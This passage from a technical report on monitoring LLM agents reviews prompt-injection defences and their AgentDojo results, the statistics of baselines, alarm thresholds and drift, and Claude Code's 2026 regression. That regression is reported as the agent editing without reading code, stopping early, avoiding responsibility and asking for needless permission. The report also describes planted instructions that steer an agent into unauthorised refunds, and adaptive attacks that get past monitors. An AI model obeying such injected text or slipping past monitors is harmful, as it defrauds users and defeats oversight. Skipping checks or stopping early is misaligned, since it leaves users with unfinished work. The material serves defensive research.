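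For the delivery question, the graph should contain only the lookup and the message, so the program would block the refund. The program is less certain to catch L R M on a genuine refund request, because the language model may make the policy check a precondition only when the refund needs the check's result or the request states the order of the steps. The shop should therefore also keep its own rule.

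Shavit tested the method on logged runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks in which attackers hide instructions in what the agent reads. These are the results for 76 tasks, without the reasoning model:

| Checks | Attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks with a flag or block | Ordinary tasks with a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | – |
| Tools only | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
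| Tools and arguments | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| All checks | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Tools and arguments, reads skipped | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |

The list of tools gives most of the protection. Checking the order of goals lowers the attack success rate by only about two percentage points and nearly doubles the share of ordinary tasks with a block. Skipping reads does not weaken security here, so the last row looks like the best compromise. On one of the three sets of graphs, adding the reasoning model to that version reduced the share of ordinary tasks with a flag or block from 27.6 to 21.1 per cent. The model cleared 7 of 28 false alarms and none of 226 harmful calls.

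The security figures were calculated as if an agent gives up when the program withholds a call, but a real agent may not. They also come from an older agent, based on GPT-4o. When Shavit tried a newer model, GPT-5.2, it didn't follow the hidden instructions in any of 20 runs, so there were no successful attacks to prevent. A simpler defence, in which a language model picks the relevant tools before the agent starts, let 6.5 per cent of attacks succeed in full runs of the older agent and didn't reduce the number of tasks it completed. Live tests have not yet shown that the graph's added complexity is worthwhile.

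### Using what the agent finds along the way

The request often doesn't determine the arguments. In Shavit's graphs, 61 per cent of the goals put no condition on the arguments. If a customer asks for a refund without naming the amount, a £400 refund on a £40 order would pass.

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, address this with policies that can refer to earlier results. For the refund agent, such a policy might be "look up order 7731, check the policy, refund no more than the price the lookup returned, then send one message". A program tracks the run's progress and denies any call the policy doesn't permit next.

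They assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and asked whether the policy left any way to carry out the attack. On AgentDojo, the policies ruled out 93 to 95 per cent of 949 attacks, depending on the model, compared with 83 to 87 per cent for a list of permitted tools. The difference was larger on Toolathlon, a set of longer tasks where the attacks misuse tools required for the task. The policies ruled out 64.6 per cent of its 212 attacks, compared with 32.4 per cent for the list. Most of the remaining attacks worked through text the agent writes, such as the body of a message, which is hard to check with code.

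With the policies, the agent completed between one and five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds instead of 548, mainly because writing the policy took 148 seconds. That would be slow for a customer waiting for a refund, though the shop could reuse one policy for similar requests.

### Is the same person still giving the tasks?

A thief who takes over a customer's account can simply ask for a refund. Every call then fits the request. The probability of the request and the action together has two factors:

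P(G, aₜ | hₜ, u) = P(G | hₜ, u) × P(aₜ | hₜ, G, u)

An intent graph tests only the second factor. To notice the thief, the shop also needs to estimate how likely this customer is to make this request, which is the first factor.

Shavit tested both kinds of evidence on 12 simulated principals, the people an agent acts for. Each had a personal mix of email, calendar, file and other tasks, and a personal pace. A session joined 20 to 30 AgentDojo tasks, or about 51 calls. Shavit then changed some sessions in one of three ways:

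- In a splice, another principal with very different habits takes over partway through.
- In drift, that other principal's tasks gradually become more frequent.
- In a hijack, hidden instructions make the agent issue malicious calls during one or two tasks.

The behavioural detectors measure how far the choice of tools, the variety of arguments and the timing of the last 20 calls are from normal. The per-session detector learns what is normal from the current session, while the per-principal detector learns it from 24 earlier sessions. In a much simpler detector, a call flagged as suspicious raises the scores of later calls within a window of ten.

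The table shows the share of affected calls that each detector caught with its threshold set to flag 5 per cent of ordinary calls by mistake. Flagging calls at random at the same rate would catch 5 per cent of affected calls.

| Detector | Splice | Drift | Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent-graph check of the current call | 5.3% | 5.0% | 76.2% |
| Recent flags carried forward | 5.8% | 5.8% | 12.0% |
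| Per-session behaviour | 11.9% | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Per-principal behaviour | 24.2% | 12.8% | 7.2% |

The per-session detector caught two to three times as many calls as the carried-forward flags in splices and drifts, and about the same share in hijacks. The flags did little better than guessing on splices and drifts because the new person's requests produce new graphs, and the calls match those graphs. Carrying flags forward also loses most of the graph check's ability to detect hijacks, probably because each false alarm in an ordinary session carries over to the calls after it.

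None of the behavioural detectors is good enough to use alone. At this threshold, an ordinary session would produce two or three false alarms, and the best detector would miss three quarters of the calls after a splice. The per-session detector can't score anything before the twentieth call, and it performed close to chance in sessions of about 20 calls. A refund run has only three or four calls, so the shop would have to build each customer's baseline from many visits. Most customers don't ask for many refunds.

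Shavit also added the graph check's scores to the per-principal detector. This reduced its detection of splices from 24.2 to 19.5 per cent and of drift from 12.8 to 9.1 per cent. He suggests tying the graph to a person's standing role instead of the current request, but hasn't tested this. A payroll request from someone in the warehouse would then stand out even if every call fitted the request. Real users may be easier to tell apart than these 12, whose tasks overlapped.

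### AttriGuard: what caused the call?

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, ask whether the agent would still make a call if the content it had read could inform it but not give it orders. They define the control effect of that content on a call c as

CEₜ(c) = log pₜ(c) − log pₜ⁰(c)

where pₜ(c) is the probability of the call given everything the agent has read, and pₜ⁰(c) is its probability when the same content has lost its power to steer. Suppose the order record in the delivery example contains a planted note, "You must refund this order in full". If the refund has a probability of 0.9 with the note as written and 0.01 without its steering effect, the control effect is log 90, or about 4.5. A lookup that is equally likely either way scores zero.

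Commercial models don't normally reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard approximates the test by running the agent's next step twice:

1. The agent proposes a call in the normal way.
2. A language model rewrites the tool results as plain statements in the third person. The note becomes "The text states that the order should be refunded in full".
3. The agent chooses its next step again, with the same request and earlier calls but the rewritten results.
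4. If the same call reappears, it goes ahead. If the agent chooses the same tool with different arguments, an LLM judge decides whether the original call fits the request. If the tool doesn't reappear, AttriGuard blocks the call and reminds the agent of the user's task.

On AgentDojo, four standard attacks succeeded in an average of 16.9 per cent of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15.5 per cent with Llama 3.3 70B. AttriGuard reduced both rates to zero. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 60 to 54 per cent with Llama but rose with Gemini. Running time roughly tripled, from 11 to 32 seconds for Gemini and from 14 to 41 for Llama.

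He and colleagues also tested the defence against an automated attacker that adapted to it, making 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in 6.6 per cent of cases with Gemini and 9.8 per cent with Llama, while the other defences they tested let through between 25 and 82 per cent. Every successful attack got the agent to visit a particular website, which could pass for a sensible way to find more information.

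Independent tests are less favourable. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) point out that a legitimate call can depend on a tool's result. For example, an agent asked to pay Alice may need to look up her account number. The researchers built 24 pairs of actions. Both actions in a pair used the same tool, but one was authorised (such as paying Alice) and the other was not (such as paying Mallory). They ran each action through AttriGuard ten times.

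| | Authorised | Unauthorised |
|---|---|---|
| Passed because the same call reappeared | 70 of 240 | 138 of 240 |
| Blocked by the judge, among calls that reached it | 112 of 169 | 86 of 101 |
| Blocked overall | 47.1% | 36.3% |

The judge was stricter with unauthorised calls, but fewer of them reached it. The overall difference is uncertain because its 95 per cent interval includes zero, but the test provides no evidence that AttriGuard can distinguish authorised from unauthorised calls in these pairs, which are deliberately difficult. In complete runs of 14 natural tasks with conflicting instructions in the content, AttriGuard reduced the rate of the unauthorised outcome from 24.3 to 2.9 per cent. However, the user did not get the intended result in any of the nine runs where AttriGuard blocked an authorised action.

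*Standing, Not Truth* (2026) ran AttriGuard's published code on 348 ordinary cases in which an agent chose a software package. AttriGuard disturbed the choice in 6.9 per cent of them, and each check needed four model calls. False blocks at this rate could be tolerable if the check runs only before payments, but disruptive if it runs before every lookup.

### Vague requests, wrong intentions and changed plans

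A vague request provides little information for building a baseline. If a user says "handle my inbox", Sapien writes a broad policy. If the user says "reply to Bob" and there are two Bobs, it permits replies to both. Tiffany and colleagues suggest asking the user to clarify, but haven't built this. An intent graph has the same weakness, because it constrains only what the request determines.

Some requests, such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", require the agent to read other content to find out what to do. Sapien first permits only reading the list, then writes a second policy from its contents. This limits the agent to the listed tasks, but anyone who can edit the list can add a task. AttriGuard doesn't try to protect tasks that a user has fully delegated to outside content.

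The language model can also misread a clear request. Shavit's graphs left out a tool that the agent used in about 15 per cent of ordinary runs, and the reasoning model corrected only some of the resulting blocks. One of Sapien's policies required the name "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury". Another misnamed an argument and so left the real one unrestricted. Sapien has the model check its own draft, but this evidently doesn't catch every error. AttriGuard doesn't write a plan, but on long tasks the second choice can differ from the first for harmless reasons. With Llama, the share of travel tasks completed fell by roughly 20 per cent. He et al. suggest asking the user to confirm a flagged call instead of blocking it.

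An agent may also change its plan for a good reason, such as a broken tool. When Sapien denies a call, it returns the condition the call failed, so the agent can try another way. On Toolathlon, agents resolved 84 per cent of denials within one retry. On AgentDojo, agents made an allowed call after only 17 of 54 denials, mostly because the task required the call that was denied. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) describes a system that can instead ask the user to decide.

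Sometimes the user changes the task. Suppose the customer who asked about order 7731 learns that the parcel is lost and then asks for a refund. The refund is now legitimate, although it would have been alarming before the request. Shavit's method creates a new graph for each new task, but the shop has to recognise the second message as a new task. Brömme recommends recording which version of the expectations applied at each point and when it changed. Reviewers can then judge the refund against the second request without excusing a refund that the agent paid before the customer asked.

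## How much data does a baseline need, and where should the alarm threshold lie?

In the refund shop's 100 past runs, the agent never issued a refund without a policy check. Either it never skips the check, or it does so too rarely to have shown up in 100 runs. More runs would help the shop tell which and set its alarm threshold more precisely.

### What has the baseline not yet seen?

The probability of missing a rare branch in n independent runs, (1 − p)ⁿ, is 5 per cent when the branch's share of runs, p, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the agent never skips the check in 100 runs, the shop can be 95 per cent confident that it skips the check in no more than about 3 per cent of runs. The same limit applies to a tool that the agent is allowed to use but did not call in those runs. For an agent with 10,000 runs a day, 3 per cent is 300 runs.

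Drug-safety specialists apply the rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 and advises reviewers to consider how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. For the shop, thoroughness depends on the tracing. If half the calls to a tool never reach the traces, a count of zero is much weaker evidence.

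The Good–Turing estimate gives the share of future runs whose sequence will be new to the baseline. It divides the number of sequences seen exactly once by the number of runs. If 12 of 300 runs had a sequence seen only once, about 4 per cent of future runs will have a new sequence. This works because a run picked at random from the 300 has a sequence new to the other 299 only if that sequence occurred once, which is true of 12 runs.

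None of the shop's three sequences occurred only once, so its estimate is zero. That is a best guess, not an upper limit, and it was too low, because L R M, the refund with no policy check, has already appeared. SWE-agent's 2,000 runs, by contrast, followed 1,730 different sequences, so at least 1,460 of those sequences occurred only once. At least 73 per cent of its future runs should therefore follow a new sequence.

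### How long should the warm-up be?

A baseline built from pairs of consecutive steps needs less data, because the same pairs recur in many runs. Cho and colleagues calculate how many runs N are enough to see every pair at least once with probability 1 − δ:

N ≥ (1/p) × ln(r/δ)

Here r is the number of different pairs, and each appears in at least a proportion p of runs. For SWE-agent, with 51 pairs, a p of 1 per cent and a δ of 5 per cent, the baseline needs about 693 runs. The refund agent's graph has eight arrows, so the shop would need 508 runs to see every arrow that appears in at least 1 per cent of runs. The shop's 100 runs are almost enough for a p of 5 per cent, which requires 102.

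The formula assumes independent runs, but Cho and colleagues found that dependence between runs raised the number needed by about 11 per cent on average. Their method also drops most pairs seen only once, so it needs somewhat more data than the formula suggests. In practice, the share of steps that the SWE-agent graph could replay levelled off within the first few hundred runs, although rare commands kept adding new states.

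AWS recommends collecting a baseline for two to four weeks but gives no supporting data, and the number of runs this produces depends on the agent. An agent with five requests a day would produce 70 to 140 runs, too few to show rare behaviour. One with 10,000 requests a day would produce 693 runs in under two hours, but they might all come from a single quiet morning. A sensible warm-up therefore has a minimum number of runs and covers a full business cycle, such as a week including the weekend or a month including the closing of accounts. The shop can still monitor the agent from the first run by checking it against the written rule that every refund needs a policy check.

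### Setting a threshold from clean runs

Most detectors give each run a score, and someone has to decide how high a score should raise an alarm. One method compares the new run's score with the scores of n clean runs, which staff have reviewed and accepted. The conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of clean runs scoring at least as high) / (n + 1)

The shop chooses an acceptable false positive rate α and flags any run with p ≤ α. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the same formula for scores where low values are unusual. The paper splits the data in two, so that the detector is trained on one part and the p-values come from the other.

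Suppose the shop collects 100 more clean runs with the same mix of sequences as the first 100. It scores them with the earlier distance measure, which uses the number of calls to each tool.

| New run | Score | Clean runs at least as high | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| L P R M, usual refund | 0.3 | 100 | 101/101 = 1 |
| L P M, refusal | 0.8 | 30 | 31/101 = 0.31 |
| L R M, no policy check | 5.0 | 0 | 1/101 = 0.0099 |
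| L L P R M, harmless double lookup | 5.0 | 0 | 1/101 = 0.0099 |

With 100 clean runs, p can't fall below 1/101, so the detector would never raise an alarm if the shop set α at 0.5 per cent. *ConfGuard* (2026), a paper on monitoring agents for industrial maintenance, points out that an α of 5 per cent requires at least 19 clean runs.

A p-value of 0.0099 means that about 1 per cent of clean runs would score this high. It is not the probability that the run is acceptable, as the harmless double lookup shows.

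The method keeps the false positive rate at or below α, but only on average over many possible sets of clean runs. Bates and colleagues warn that a company with one unlucky set can get too many false alarms for as long as it uses that set. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that 95 per cent confidence in one particular threshold requires 59 independent clean cases for a false positive rate of 5 per cent and 29 for 10 per cent. By the rule of three, if the threshold is the highest score among 59 clean cases, the share of future clean cases above it is probably no more than 3/59, or about 5 per cent. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent clean cases, so the procedure set no threshold.

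The threshold also depends on whether false alarms are counted per step or per run. If a detector flags 5 per cent of ordinary steps and its errors are independent, it will flag 19 per cent of ordinary four-step runs and 40 per cent of ordinary ten-step runs. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* sets a conformal threshold for individual steps, so its guarantee covers steps, not whole runs. To control false alarms per run, the shop can set the threshold from the highest score in each clean run.

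Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *PrefixGuard* for a monitor that predicts during a run whether the run will fail. They set the threshold for a false positive rate of 10 per cent. The actual rate was 7 to 9 per cent on web-browsing tasks and 11 to 13 per cent on customer-service tasks, so the method worked roughly as intended.

Gao's results on AgentDojo were worse. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and a case counted as a false alarm if any safe attempt triggered the monitor. Thresholds meant to give a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent gave rates of 18.7 to 20.0 per cent. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, yet at its 5 per cent threshold it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out an attack. AUROC averages performance over all thresholds, including many that would produce too many alarms to be practical.

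### When clean runs are a poor guide

The conformal guarantee assumes that the clean runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order wouldn't change the probabilities. An acceptable new run is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of scores.

This assumption fails for agents whenever something changes between the clean runs and the new one. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists prompts, the model, the retrieval system, the tools, user feedback and the rules for refusing requests as things that can change after deployment. The refund shop's customers also change, since more of them return unwanted presents in January than in June. An attacker who studies the detector is a harder problem, because he can choose runs with low scores.

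The method doesn't check whether its assumption holds, but the shop may be able to tell from the results when it fails. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) describes a security agent whose detector lists every label it can't rule out for an event. Empty lists should be rare on familiar data, but 96 to 100 per cent of the lists were empty on data from a different source. Similarly, if the shop sets α at 1 per cent and the detector suddenly flags 30 per cent of runs, either the agent has gone badly wrong or the clean runs are out of date. New clean runs would fix an outdated threshold, whereas a threshold that adjusts itself can also adjust to a slow fault and miss it, as *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) argues.

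Mistakes in the clean set also do harm. Suppose two of the shop's 100 "clean" runs had skipped the policy check and nobody noticed. A new L R M run would then have a p-value of 3/101, or about 3 per cent, and a threshold of 2 per cent would not flag it. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that bad examples usually make the detector too lenient, so it misses faults.

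### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose an agent runs 100,000 times a day and 100 of those runs are bad. Its detector has 95 per cent recall and a 2 per cent false positive rate, which would look very good in most of the tests described so far.

| | Runs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 100 | 95 |
| Acceptable | 99,900 | 1,998 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,093 |

Precision is 95/2,093, or 4.5 per cent, so there are about 21 false alerts for every true one. If each alert takes three minutes to review, the company needs about 13 people working full days to review them all.

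Improving recall so that the detector caught all 100 bad runs would raise precision only to 4.8 per cent, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 8.7 per cent. For equal numbers of true and false alerts, the false positive rate would have to fall to 95/99,900, or about 0.095 per cent. Setting a conformal threshold that strict requires about 1,050 clean runs, and being 95 per cent confident that the true false positive rate is no higher requires about 3,150.

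Axelsson (2000) made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, of which 20 come from break-ins. Even if a detector caught all 20 and had a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, only about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2 per cent would be real.

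Axelsson thought that staff would learn to ignore a detector with so many false alarms, even if they had time to investigate them all. He based this on studies of operators in workplaces such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings are false. He knew of no such experiments in intrusion detection. The effect may be weaker for a small shop with 100 runs a day, where the same detector would give about two false alerts daily. But that shop would wait more than ten days on average for a true alert.

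A second check can remove many of the false alerts. If an LLM judge reviews all 2,093 alerts and keeps 90 per cent of the true ones and 5 per cent of the false ones, about 86 true and 100 false alerts remain, a precision of 46 per cent. This calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent of the detector's. If both misclassify the same unusual but harmless runs, the improvement will be smaller.

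### What should happen after an alert?

Whether an alert is good enough to act on depends on the action. According to *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, responding to every alarm is too costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. The shop has several options in between:

| Response | Cost if the run was fine | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Log the alert | Almost none | The agent looks up the same order twice |
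| Review the run afterwards | A few minutes of staff time | The agent refuses a refund after an unusual series of calls |
| Pause before the next call | The customer waits | The agent is about to pay, but the trace has no policy check |
| Stop the run and withdraw access | The customer's request fails | The agent tries to send order records to an outside address |

Let q be the probability that a flagged run is bad, H the harm that a response would prevent and C the cost of responding to a good run. The response is worthwhile if qH > (1 − q)C, which is the same as

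q > C / (C + H)

Suppose a wrongful refund costs the shop £40 and a needless pause costs it £1. Pausing is worthwhile if q is above 1/41, or 2.4 per cent, which the precision of 4.5 per cent calculated above exceeds. If stopping a good run costs £20 in lost business, q has to be above 20/60, or 33 per cent. The same alert can therefore justify a pause but not a stop. This assumes that reviewers check paused runs carefully, which is doubtful when 21 of every 22 are fine.

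Severity and reversibility both affect H. A £400 refund justifies a pause on weaker evidence than a £40 one. If the payment provider lets the shop cancel a refund within 24 hours, a same-day review prevents most of the harm, so there is less reason to keep the customer waiting. But a message to the wrong customer can't be recalled, so the check has to come before M. Stopping a run can also cause harm. If the shop stops it between R and M, the customer gets the money but no explanation.

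Late alerts leave fewer options. Huang and colleagues compared PrefixGuard with a simpler detector based on step counts. On three of their four benchmarks, the simpler detector caught every failed run, but with only 4 to 8 per cent of the run left on average. PrefixGuard caught 56 to 93 per cent of failures across the four benchmarks, with 15 to 39 per cent of the run left. The simpler detector might be the better choice for a review the next morning, but the shop needs the earlier warning to prevent a payment.

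### Testing a baseline before use

A fair test uses tasks that were not used to build the baseline or set the threshold, because reusing tasks inflates the scores. It also needs known faults, which the shop can make by editing good traces. Deleting P from L P R M gives L R M, swapping P and R gives L R P M, and adding a zero to the amount gives a £400 refund on a £40 order.

The shop should report recall separately for each type of fault. Cho and colleagues' graphs rejected 77 to 100 per cent of runs with a substituted, inserted or swapped step, but were worse at detecting deleted steps. An average over all four types would hide that weakness, which is the one that matters most for L R M. By the rule of three, a detector that catches all 60 examples of a fault may still miss up to 5 per cent of such faults in future.

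An edited trace doesn't show what the agent would have done after the fault. To find out, the shop can connect the agent to a dummy payment system, make the policy tool fail, and see whether the agent still pays.

The dummy system also lets the shop run the same request several times to measure ordinary variation. If ten runs of one valid request include both L P R M and P L R M, the baseline should accept both. Ten runs of each of 30 requests still count as only 30 cases because, as Gao points out, repeats of one case aren't independent samples. Thirty cases are just enough to set a threshold for a false positive rate of 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but too few for 5 per cent.

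Before an alert can pause or stop anything, the shop should let the detector run on live traffic and only log its alerts. The logs show whether the share of flagged runs is close to what the threshold was set to produce. They are much less useful for finding missed faults. In the example with 100,000 runs a day, the detector leaves about 97,900 runs unflagged, and 5 of them are bad. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged runs has only a 5 per cent chance of including even one of those 5. Seeded faults are therefore a more practical way to estimate recall when bad runs are this rare.

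## How is gradual change in an agent's behaviour measured?

One run of L R M, the refund with no policy check, is a problem by itself, but other changes are visible only across many runs. If the refund agent gradually refuses fewer customers, every run may still follow a familiar sequence, and a threshold for single runs won't flag any of them. This is drift, a change over time in the distribution of an agent's behaviour. To measure it, the shop has to compare two sets of runs.

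| Sequence | First 100 runs | Next 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| L P R M, usual refund | 60 | 75 |
| L P M, refusal | 30 | 15 |
| P L R M, policy first | 10 | 10 |

Refusals have halved. The agent may have changed, or the second batch may differ by chance.

### Comparing two periods

The chi-squared statistic adds up the gaps between the observed counts O and the expected counts E:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

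If the shop treats its baseline as exact, it expects 60, 30 and 10 runs, so χ² is 15²/60 + 15²/30 + 0 = 11.25. With three sequences, the p-value is e^(−χ²/2), or about 0.004. An agent that had the baseline's mix would produce a difference at least this large about four times in 1,000.

However, the first 100 runs are also a sample. An agent that refuses 25 per cent of customers in the long run could easily refuse 30 in one batch of 100. A fairer test assumes that both batches come from the same mix of outcomes and estimates that mix by averaging them, which makes E 67.5, 22.5 and 10 for each batch. Chi-squared, now summed over all six counts, falls to 6.67, and p rises to about 0.036. This is still some evidence of a shift, but much weaker than in the first test.

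A p-value depends on the number of runs as well as the size of the change. With the same shares but only 20 runs in each period, p would be 0.51. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures size alone. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of sequence i in the two periods and mᵢ is their average, then

JS = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ)

It is 0 for identical mixes and ln 2, or 0.693, for mixes with no sequence in common. The shop's value is only 0.017 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), even though refusals halved. For reference, two batches of 100 runs from an unchanged agent with three sequences would differ by about 0.005 on average, and by more than 0.015 in one comparison in 20.

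Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses the term "null test" for this kind of check, which compares a model with itself to see how much difference appears. Kaplan also recommends stating how large a change a negative result could have missed. If the shop had found 30 refusals in both periods, the 95 per cent interval for the change would still run from about −13 to +13 percentage points. With 1,000 runs per period at the same refusal rate, it would run from about −4 to +4.

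Single runs still need to be checked alongside these tests. Suppose one of the 75 usual refunds in the second period had been L R M. Adding that fourth sequence would raise the p-value from 0.036 to about 0.059, so the evidence of a shift would look weaker even though the agent had done something worse. Frequent testing also makes false alarms more likely. With 52 independent weekly tests at a 5 per cent threshold, the shop would have a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

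### Why runs are the unit

The shop would miss this shift if it compared tool calls instead of runs. R rises from 70 of 370 calls to 85 of 385, which gives a chi-squared of only 1.15 (p about 0.76). L, P and M each appear once in every run and make up most of the calls, so the extra R calls change the overall mix only slightly.

Counting calls can also cause a false alarm. If the mix of runs stayed the same but one customer's request made the agent look up 100 extra orders, chi-squared would be about 22 (p below 0.001), even though only one run was unusual. The test assumes independent observations, but calls in the same run influence each other. In *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), a tool call that departed from the usual path made the next call more likely to depart from it too.

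Runs also aren't always independent, as Gao's point about repeating one case implies. If one customer sends the same complaint ten times, the shop should count it once.

### Are fewer refusals an error?

The test can't answer this, because the share of each sequence depends on both the agent and its tasks:

P(sequence) = Σ P(sequence | G) × P(G)

where the sum is over tasks G. Suppose 70 of the first 100 customers were entitled to a refund and the agent decided every case correctly. At least two explanations then fit the next 100 runs equally well:

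| Explanation | Entitled customers | Correct refunds | Correct refusals | Wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customers changed | 85 | 85 | 15 | 0 |
| The agent changed | 70 | 70 | 15 | 15 |

Both cases produce 85 refunds and 15 refusals, so they have the same chi-squared and divergence. To tell them apart, the shop needs to determine who was entitled to a refund without relying on the agent's decision, for example by applying a fixed rule to the order data. It can then compare the refusal rate among customers who weren't entitled. AWS similarly recommends separating data drift (the inputs change), concept drift (the relationship between inputs and outputs changes) and performance drift (the outputs get worse), because each needs a different repair.

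### What causes a shift?

A new model version is the obvious cause of a change in an agent's behaviour, and the provider may not announce it. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used GPT-4o as an evaluator for agents that adapt to feedback. A measure of the evaluator's influence averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026. In June, with the same protocol and the same dated model name, it was exactly zero in all eight runs. The paper concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation. That may be right, but a measurement fault could also produce eight exact zeros.

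Smaller differences are even harder to attribute. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next. The paper suggests an unannounced infrastructure change as the cause, but ordinary randomness could explain a single failure just as well.

Prompts and tool descriptions change more often than models do. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) captured the first request that 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to their models. The instructions and tool definitions changed across releases, and only 48 per cent of the changes the team examined had a directly stated reason. OpenCode, one of the agents, had 930 stable releases between June 2025 and August 2026, or about two a day, so a two-week baseline could mix behaviour from nearly 30 versions.

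An agent's tools can change even if its developers do nothing. *ProbeID* (2026) tracked tools that agents reach through MCP, the standard for calling tools on other servers, and found that seven drifted over 77 days. It excluded three others because their changes came from the measuring setup.

An agent that keeps notes between runs can change its behaviour without an update. If the refund agent once recorded that a manager had waived a policy check, it might skip the check for the next customer.

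An agent's measured behaviour can also change because users give it different tasks. Anthropic studied its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that the share of sessions spent debugging fell by nearly half over seven months, as people used the agent more for tasks such as running code and analysing data. Comparing later sessions with a baseline from the first month would show a large shift even if the agent treated each kind of task as before.

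### Agent Drift and its stability index

The Agent Stability Index combines many signs of drift into one number. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes twelve measures in four weighted groups:

| Group | Weight | What the three measures cover |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Meaning of outputs, reasoning steps, calibration of confidence |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice of tools, order of calls, arguments |
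| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Agreement, messages per handover, division of roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of replies, new types of error, human interventions |

The three measures of tool use are:

- the chi-squared statistic for how often the agent calls each tool in different time windows;
- the Levenshtein distance between tool sequences, which is the edit count in Yagubyan's similarity measure;
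- the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the arguments in two periods, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

If C, T, I and B are the averages of the three measures in each group, the index is

ASI = 0.30C + 0.25T + 0.25I + 0.20B

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect stability. Rath doesn't explain how to convert the raw values to this scale, although chi-squared and the Kullback–Leibler divergence have no fixed upper limit. The divergence is infinite if the first period contains a value that the second doesn't. This would happen with almost any two sets of the refund agent's order numbers.

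Rath takes the first 20 interactions of each workflow as the baseline and calculates the index over rolling windows of 50. An alarm goes off when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. A baseline of only 20 interactions can miss normal behaviour. If they were refund runs, there would be a 12 per cent chance that none of them was P L R M, which makes up a tenth of the shop's normal runs.

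The weights also make the index insensitive to a single serious change. If one measure falls from 1 to 0 and the others stay perfect, the index drops by 0.10 at most. At least three measures would have to fall to 0 to bring it below 0.75. Kaplan found a similar problem in a preliminary test of fine-tuned models, where an overall score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't change although two of them had clearly shifted.

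Rath simulated all 847 workflows in the study, modelling the behaviour of GPT-4 and two Claude 3 models in office automation, financial analysis and compliance work. Detectable drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions. Workflows with an index below 0.70 succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for those above 0.85. Human interventions rose from 0.31 to 0.98 per task. Three remedies together reduced drift by 81.5 per cent: summarising old history, sending work to more stable agents, and adding examples from the baseline period to the prompt.

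These numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions and don't measure how often real agents drift. The comparison of interventions is also partly circular, because the rate of human intervention is one of the twelve measures that determine which workflows count as drifting. The paper's limitations section confusingly describes the data as coming from enterprise applications in financial services, with observation windows of up to 18 months.

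Rath reports no validation of the weights, such as a comparison with equal weights or a test of whether they predict failures in real agents. The twelve measures are a useful list of things to log, but the 0.75 threshold has no empirical support. A quarter of the index would also be meaningless for the refund shop, because it has only one agent.

### Changes measured in real agents

Better evidence comes from Claude Code in early 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, who directs AMD's AI group, analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had stopped researching code first and started with edits instead. Claw Times, citing The Register, reports that the agent went from reading code an average of 6.6 times before an edit to 2. A script that detected the agent stopping early, avoiding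 responsibility or asking for unnecessary permission had no hits before 8 March and about ten a day for the rest of the month.

The data came from one team that described its work as very consistent, so a change of task is a less likely explanation than it would be across all users. But the jump from exactly zero is convincing only if the script was already running before 8 March.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

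| Change | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April |
| A bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March | 10 April |
| A prompt instruction limited the length of replies | 16 April | 20 April |

The dates of the three changes only partly fit the audit. Lower effort could explain a change in early March, but the bug started too late to explain it, and the April prompt can't have affected March's figures. TechRadar reports that Laurenzo dated the decline to around February, before all three changes. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account doesn't verify every claim in the audit.

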